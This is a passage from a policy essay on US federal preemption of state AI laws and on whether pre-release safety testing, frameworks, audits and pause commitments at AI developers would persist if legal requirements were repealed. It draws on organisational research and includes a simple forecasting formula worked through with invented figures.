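Under the June draft, the federal duties and the limit on the states would have expired together, so if Congress did nothing, states could have enforced their own laws again. Companies that wanted a single national rule would therefore have had a reason to support renewing both, including their own duties. The July bill lost this advantage, because companies would keep their protection from state law without having to return to Congress.

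State politicians objected even to three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use such a provision in court to strike down state measures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, was among them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), his bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in Utah's Senate after the White House opposed it. The July version of the federal bill would block most of what Fiefia's bill contained.

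"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Because AI changes so fast, he thinks many legislatures should stay free to act, so that states can test different approaches and Congress can learn from them. Schruers worries about the cost of following all their laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock weighed both concerns and called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

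On November 19, Trahan announced "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. States could then correct a federal rule that was too weak, but not one that was too strict or aimed at the wrong risk. Courts or officials would also have to decide whether a state law counts as "more protective" if, for example, it requires developers to report incidents sooner than the federal law does but covers fewer kinds of incident.

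Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the change by December 1 and that Trahan may proceed without him. The midterm elections had just given Democrats majorities in both houses, so the elections probably influenced the new version, as did what legislators had learned about AI.

### Fixing the duty and leaving the method open

A law can make the duty to test permanent and leave the choice of tests to people who can change them more easily. This would address much of the case for both lasting and revisable requirements, because developers would know that they will always need evaluators, and evaluators could drop a test once more advanced models had made it obsolete.

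The July bill partly takes this approach. Developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them at least once a year. An organization applying for a licence to assess the largest developers would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. Once licensed, it would report at least every six months. If it learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer.

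Methods could still become entrenched even if no law prescribes them. American personnel managers came to believe that the law required procedures their own occupation had invented. The bill would encourage something similar, because frameworks must explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices and auditors must follow generally accepted methods. A verification organization that acted consistently with its legal duties and official guidance would also have a complete defence against a claim of willful misconduct. If an evaluator knew of a better test that the guidance didn't mention, her employer might well prefer the familiar one.

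Formal standards would also make these requirements harder to revise. Schruers wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That's a fair request, since developers can't prepare for an audit without knowing its criteria. But standards take years to write, as the European delay showed, and the people who wrote one may be reluctant to start again when a new model makes it obsolete.

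The bill addresses obsolete methods by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an organization whose methods no longer work. That might be effective if only one organization had fallen behind. But if all of them relied on the same outdated test, revoking every licence would leave the largest developers with nobody to hire for an assessment that the law required. The Under Secretary would then face strong pressure to find that the test still worked.

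Keeping requirements somewhat fixed is useful because evaluators need to repeat a test to compare this year's model with last year's. Running an old test alongside its replacement for a release or two would help them tell a change in the model from a change in the test. But this takes time just before a launch, when a company has the least to spare. Managers would be tempted to keep only one test, and the old one would have an advantage because staff already know how to run it and it is already on the release form.

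## Can the transition be predicted?

A practice is entrenched if it lasts without the directive that required it, so we can't predict that a practice will last by calling it entrenched. If developers stopped testing a month after the directive's repeal, we would conclude that testing had never been entrenched.

To predict whether a practice will outlast a directive, an observer has to measure something other than its survival while the directive is still in force, and then see whether the practice continues without it. Tolbert and Zucker complained in 1994 that institutional theorists had no standard set of variables. They contrasted this with population ecology, the study of how kinds of organization spread and die out, which has standard measures of density.

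### Five things to ask about a practice

One candidate, from Goodman and Dean's *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change* (1982), predates that complaint. They defined an institutionalized act as behaviour that two or more people perform, that persists over time, and that exists as a social fact independent of any particular person. Because this definition includes persistence, using it to predict persistence would be circular. But they also split institutionalization into five facets, and an interviewer can ask about each of these on a single day. Goodman and Dean did not write the questions about testing below.

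| Facet | What to ask about a pre-release test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do staff know what the test involves? |
| Performance | How many of the people who should run it do so? |
| Preferences | Do they privately approve of running it? |
| Norms | Do they know that colleagues run it, and agree that it is appropriate? |
| Values | Do they share the wider value behind it, such as caution before a release? |

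Goodman and Dean expected people to acquire these five in order, so a practice supported by shared values would also have the other four. They counted a practice as institutionalized only once norms or values supported it.

Goodman and Dean tried the scheme on nine organizations that had started major changes to working life four or five years earlier, such as self-governing work groups or, in one case, productivity bonuses. After 25 to 30 hours of interviews at each, they rated five of the nine low on performance. Only two had reached a moderate or high level of institutionalization overall. The facets did mostly appear in the expected order.

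All nine organizations trained their staff thoroughly at the start, so initial training couldn't explain why the change took hold better in some than in others. But six gave newcomers little or no training in the new way of working. In the three where the change took hold best, newcomers could hardly avoid learning about it. At one of them, for example, everyone attended a monthly bonus meeting. A release form that new employees can't bypass might similarly make sure they learn about an AI test.

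One of the best-established programmes had begun as an order from the organization, although Goodman and Dean expected people to be more committed to what they had chosen freely. A practice can therefore last even if it starts as an order.

We can't tell from these findings how well the scheme predicts, because Goodman and Dean's interviews measured the facets and their supposed causes at the same time. An organization might train newcomers well because the programme is already thriving. Goodman and Dean said they were using the data to generate ideas, and they didn't return to see whether the high-scoring programmes had lasted.

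The scheme could also miss some durable practices. Goodman and Dean assumed that a practice becomes institutionalized only if the people who follow it privately approve of it, but a team could keep a routine it considers useless even after the requirement is repealed.

### A questionnaire tested against later use

The other candidate comes from research on health care. Normalization process theory explains how a new practice becomes an ordinary part of the job through four kinds of work: staff make sense of the practice, commit to it as a legitimate part of their role, carry it out together, and judge its effects. Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, turned the theory into a 20-item questionnaire called NoMAD. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "The staff agree that the [intervention] is worthwhile".

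Finch and colleagues collected 831 questionnaires from six projects, which ranged from digital health records to a sports programme, although only 522 people answered any of the items about the theory. The answers were consistent with each other. The total score correlated at 0.58 with people's expectation that the practice would become normal, and at 0.48 with their sense that it already was. But the same people answered all the questions, so generally optimistic employees would push up both figures. Finch and colleagues acknowledged that someone still had to test whether the scores were linked to actual results.

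*Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics* (Williams, Choy-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at clinics for young people in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada. The clinics were introducing software that asks patients or their caregivers about symptoms before each session and shows the therapist whether treatment is working. Every clinic received training and technical help, and about half, chosen at random, also received a year of coaching for their managers. Six months after the coaching ended, 144 clinicians at 19 clinics answered the NoMAD questions. The software then recorded for 16 months whether each clinic was still using it.

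Coaching raised the scores by about one standard deviation, which suggests that managers can change whatever NoMAD measures. The scores also predicted later use. Williams and colleagues found that clinics at the 75th percentile of scores were about three times as likely as clinics at the 25th to be using the software in the first month, and nearly 16 times as likely in the last month (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 23).

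The second ratio is so large mainly because low-scoring clinics had almost stopped using the software. High-scoring clinics had about a 50% chance of using it in any month, so the ratios imply that the chance at low-scoring clinics fell from about 17% to 3%. A low score therefore predicted failure better than a high score predicted survival. The measure of survival was also lenient, since a clinic counted as using the software if it recorded a single patient's symptoms that month.

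Williams and colleagues adjusted for the size of each clinic and whether its managers had received coaching, but not for how much the clinic was already using the software. Clinicians who use a system every week are more likely to say that it fits their work and to be using it the next month. NoMAD may therefore have predicted future use partly by detecting present use. Nearly every company will do what a law requires while the law is in force, so knowing that a company currently follows a practice would be of little help in predicting whether the practice will last.

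The trial also did not withdraw a requirement. The coaching had ended, but the clinics still had the software and technical help for free. The result is the best evidence so far that a questionnaire can predict whether a practice lasts, but it applies more to fading enthusiasm than to the repeal of a requirement.

Researchers could easily adapt the questions for evaluators at AI companies, but getting honest answers would be harder. A state attorney general could demand the answers, and a company under investigation would not want them to show its own evaluators calling a required test pointless.

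### Fast adoption and lasting adoption

Some theorists predict how durable a practice will be from how it was introduced. Lawrence, Winn and Jennings (2001), in *The temporal dynamics of institutionalization*, argued that how quickly a practice becomes institutionalized, and how stable it is, depend on which of four mechanisms its supporters use: influence, force, discipline or domination.

Release testing offers plausible examples of all four. A respected evaluator uses influence when they persuade colleagues elsewhere that a test is worth running. A regulator uses force when it blocks a launch until the company runs the test. Discipline could mean training and regular reviews that teach evaluators to judge their own work by the test. Domination could be release software that blocks any model without a test result, whatever anyone thinks of the test.

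The examples suggest why the speed at which a practice takes hold might not predict how long it lasts. The regulator's order should work faster than persuasion because nobody has to agree with it, but the regulator must be ready to repeat it. The release software also works quickly and needs no repeated orders, though an executive can have it rewritten. Training takes years and may outlast both. If this is right, the rapid spread of safety frameworks since 2023 is little evidence of how long they will last.

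Lawrence and colleagues' theory is hard to use for forecasting because real requirements usually combine several mechanisms. California's law threatens fines, but it also makes companies write, publish and review their own rules every year. A forecaster would need to know which of these has the most effect, and people inside the company may disagree about that.

### How long will the law itself last?

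A forecast also has to estimate how long the requirement will last, because a practice only has to survive repeal if the requirement is repealed. Researchers can estimate this from records of when legislatures or organizations changed their rules, but the records must cover a long period. *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou, used nearly a century of Stanford University's written rules. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't yet have a long record.

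Studies of American legislation provide some guidance on what to look for. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, in "Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law" (2008), found that the political conditions under which Congress passed a major law helped predict whether later Congresses would amend it. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) looks more closely at what happens after enactment. Airline deregulation lasted because airlines reorganized their business around it. The 1986 tax reform created few new interests that would defend it, and Congress gradually put tax breaks back into the code.

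Amending a law is different from repealing it and can make a duty stricter. None of this work gives a yearly risk of repeal that we could apply directly to a new state AI law, particularly while Congress is considering whether to override such laws.

### A worked example

The two parts of the forecast can be combined in a simple formula:

practice remaining = S·c + (1 − S)·p

S is the chance that the law survives to a given date, c is the share of the required practice that developers carry out while the law is in force, and p is the share they would still carry out after repeal. The formula averages c and p, weighting c by the chance that the law survives and p by the chance that it is repealed.

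The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the legislature has a 10% chance of repealing a testing law in any year. The law's chance of surviving five years is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Suppose also that developers do 90% of the required testing while the law is in force. If they would do only 30% after repeal, the expected share of the testing done after five years is 0.59 × 90% + 0.41 × 30%, or about 65%. If they would do 80% after repeal, the expected share is about 86%.

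| Yearly risk of repeal | S after five years | Practice remaining if p = 0.3 | Practice remaining if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

When repeal is unlikely, entrenchment makes little difference over five years, because the law will probably still be in force. It makes far more difference when the law is fragile. With a yearly repeal risk of 10% and a p of 0.3, the expected share after five years is 0.65. Supporters of testing could raise it to 0.84 by cutting the yearly risk to 2%, or to 0.86 by leaving the risk alone and raising p to 0.8. After ten years, protecting the law would give 0.79 and entrenching the practice would give 0.83.

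The result of 0.65 is an average that nobody would observe, because the law would either still be in force, with 90% of the testing, or be gone, with 30%.

The formula also treats p as a single number, whereas testing would probably decline over several years after a repeal. p should also describe what developers would do in the circumstances that led to the repeal. A legislature is more likely to repeal a duty that companies find burdensome and have lobbied against, and those companies are also more likely to stop testing afterwards. An estimate of p based on companies' behaviour when they opposed the duty less would therefore be too optimistic.

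### Why p stays hidden

While the law is in force, an observer sees only compliance, c. A rate of 90% could come from companies that would keep nearly all their tests after repeal or from companies that would drop them within a month. For example, British family doctors' compliance while they were being paid did not predict how much they would cut back after the payments ended.

Asking developers whether they would keep testing without a legal requirement is easy, but their answers are weak evidence. A company that wants a good reputation will say it would continue, and one that wants the law repealed has even more reason to say so, because that would make the law seem unnecessary. Individual evaluators may be more candid, but they don't decide whether testing gets funded.

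How developers behave where the law does not apply is better evidence. A developer might train a model just below California's computing threshold and keep it off the European market. If it still tested that model as thoroughly as its larger ones, the law could not fully explain the testing. But smaller models are usually less dangerous, so lighter testing might reflect a sensible judgement about risk. The developer may also use one procedure for every model because that is easier than maintaining two, and could abandon it once the law no longer required it for any of them.

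Even a repeal would reveal p only if no other law required the same testing.

### Three duties

The predictors are useful for ranking requirements by how likely they are to last, though they can't give probabilities. Earlier evidence suggests that practices last better when they are easy to carry out, when they are part of someone's job, and when the people affected have little reason to resist. Tolbert and Zucker's work suggests two more predictors, continued support from advocates and a visible link to good results. The entries below are rough judgements based on these predictors.

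| | Publishing a framework | Outside audits | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Low once the document exists | High, and outsiders need access | Possibly enormous |
| How often staff practise it | At least once a year | Some voluntary reviews so far | Rarely |
| Does it cost more if rivals don't do it? | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, much more |
| Likely defenders | Compliance staff, customers | Auditors, perhaps insurers | Some safety staff |
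| Likely to survive without the directive? | The document, yes; its detail, less so | Uncertain | A long pause, probably not |

A framework is the most likely of the three to survive. The document already exists, and a company that withdrew it would attract criticism while saving very little. But a company could keep publishing it for years while removing the promises that constrain its decisions. A forecast that frameworks will survive is likely to come true partly because a framework without those promises would still count.

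Outside audits are harder to judge because the legal duty has barely begun. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so no company has yet built habits around them. If insurers or large customers come to rely on the reports, audits could continue even without a law. Developers might then choose cheaper auditors who ask for less access, and someone who only counted audits would miss the change.

Pausing scores worst on nearly every predictor, but a company's record is weaker evidence about pausing than about the other two. Goodman and Dean warned against judging rare behaviour by how often it occurs. For example, a self-governing work group may hardly ever hire anyone and still have a settled way of doing it. A company might have a well-understood procedure for stopping a training run and never need it. One could look for that procedure by asking who has the authority to stop a run, whether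 staff know who that is, and whether they have rehearsed the procedure.

Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause, so in principle an observer could now measure how much of the practice remains. The observer would need a situation in which the old policy clearly required a pause, and the company would presumably dispute whether such a situation had arisen.

### The forecast of 2024

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that company safety policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they reasoned that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies behind them won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A developer that began with a strong concern for safety would therefore face pressure to act like any other profit-maximizing company.

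Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Gallagher thinks the forecast came true and adds cases from other companies. In its framework, for instance, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that evaluations of the older model covered the updated mode, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

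How accurate the forecast was depends on what counts as discarding a policy. If a company has to abandon its framework altogether, the forecast has so far been wrong about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. If dropping its most demanding promise is enough, the forecast was clearly right about Anthropic. If a disputed interpretation also counts, the forecast was right in several more cases, but under that definition it would have been hard to get wrong.

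The word "inconvenient" causes a worse problem because it makes the forecast circular again. Whenever a company keeps a promise, a defender of the forecast can say that the promise had not yet become inconvenient enough. Anthropic, for example, kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse and described their burden as reasonable. To test the forecast fairly, someone would have had to estimate in 2024 how burdensome each promise might become, then check whether companies dropped the most burdensome ones first. Events since then roughly fit that pattern, but people judged the burdens after they knew the outcomes.

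The outcome also supports the prediction more than it supports the reasoning behind it. Anthropic blamed its rivals, the lack of regulation and inconclusive tests. Investor pressure may explain the concern about rivals, but a company whose founders simply wanted to stay at the frontier would have had the same concern.

Companies have reasons to keep inconvenient policies. Dropping one looks hypocritical to customers and to staff who joined because of it, and large organizations generally find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them. The effect of legal risk is less clear. If the state can sue a company over its safety promises, the company has a reason to keep them but also to make fewer.

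Hermle and Leicht were right to doubt that a voluntary policy would hold once it became expensive to follow. It would have been more accurate to predict that companies would keep the policy documents but weaken the most expensive promises in them. However, that prediction is much easier to make in 2026 than it was in 2024, so it deserves little credit.

### Too few companies, chosen cases, changing tests

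Even with better measures, forecasters would have very few companies to study. Twelve developers all keeping a practice for years after a repeal would be weaker evidence than it looks, because if each independently had a 22% chance of dropping the practice, all twelve would still keep it about one time in twenty. The companies also copy each other and hire each other's staff, so their decisions aren't independent. Twelve companies that followed one leader would provide little more evidence than the leader alone.

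AI developers are also subject to the same laws. If Congress overrode the state laws on frontier AI, the change would apply to every American developer at once, and researchers would have no comparison group like the English medical practices in the Scottish study.

The older cases are also mostly successes that researchers selected. Goodman and Dean excluded changes that had been blocked at the start and chose organizations with good records of what had happened. They also criticized the opposite habit of studying only failures and explaining them afterwards. The British medical studies are more useful here because they counted both what lasted and what didn't.

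Technical change makes it hard even to tell whether a practice has survived. Goodman and Dean describe crews who were told to speak to their counterparts on the next shift. At first every worker did. In the second year they talked only when there was a problem, and later one representative spoke for the whole crew. A count of conversations would have shown a steep drop, but Goodman and Dean did not think the practice had become less institutionalized.

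AI testing will change at least as much. If a developer replaces three weeks of questioning by biologists with two days of automated tests, it may have found a better method or just a cheaper way to comply on paper. A forecaster can prepare for this by stating in advance what the test is for, such as finding out whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Someone would still have to judge whether the new test serves that purpose, and the people best qualified to judge mostly work for the companies or depend on them for access to the models.
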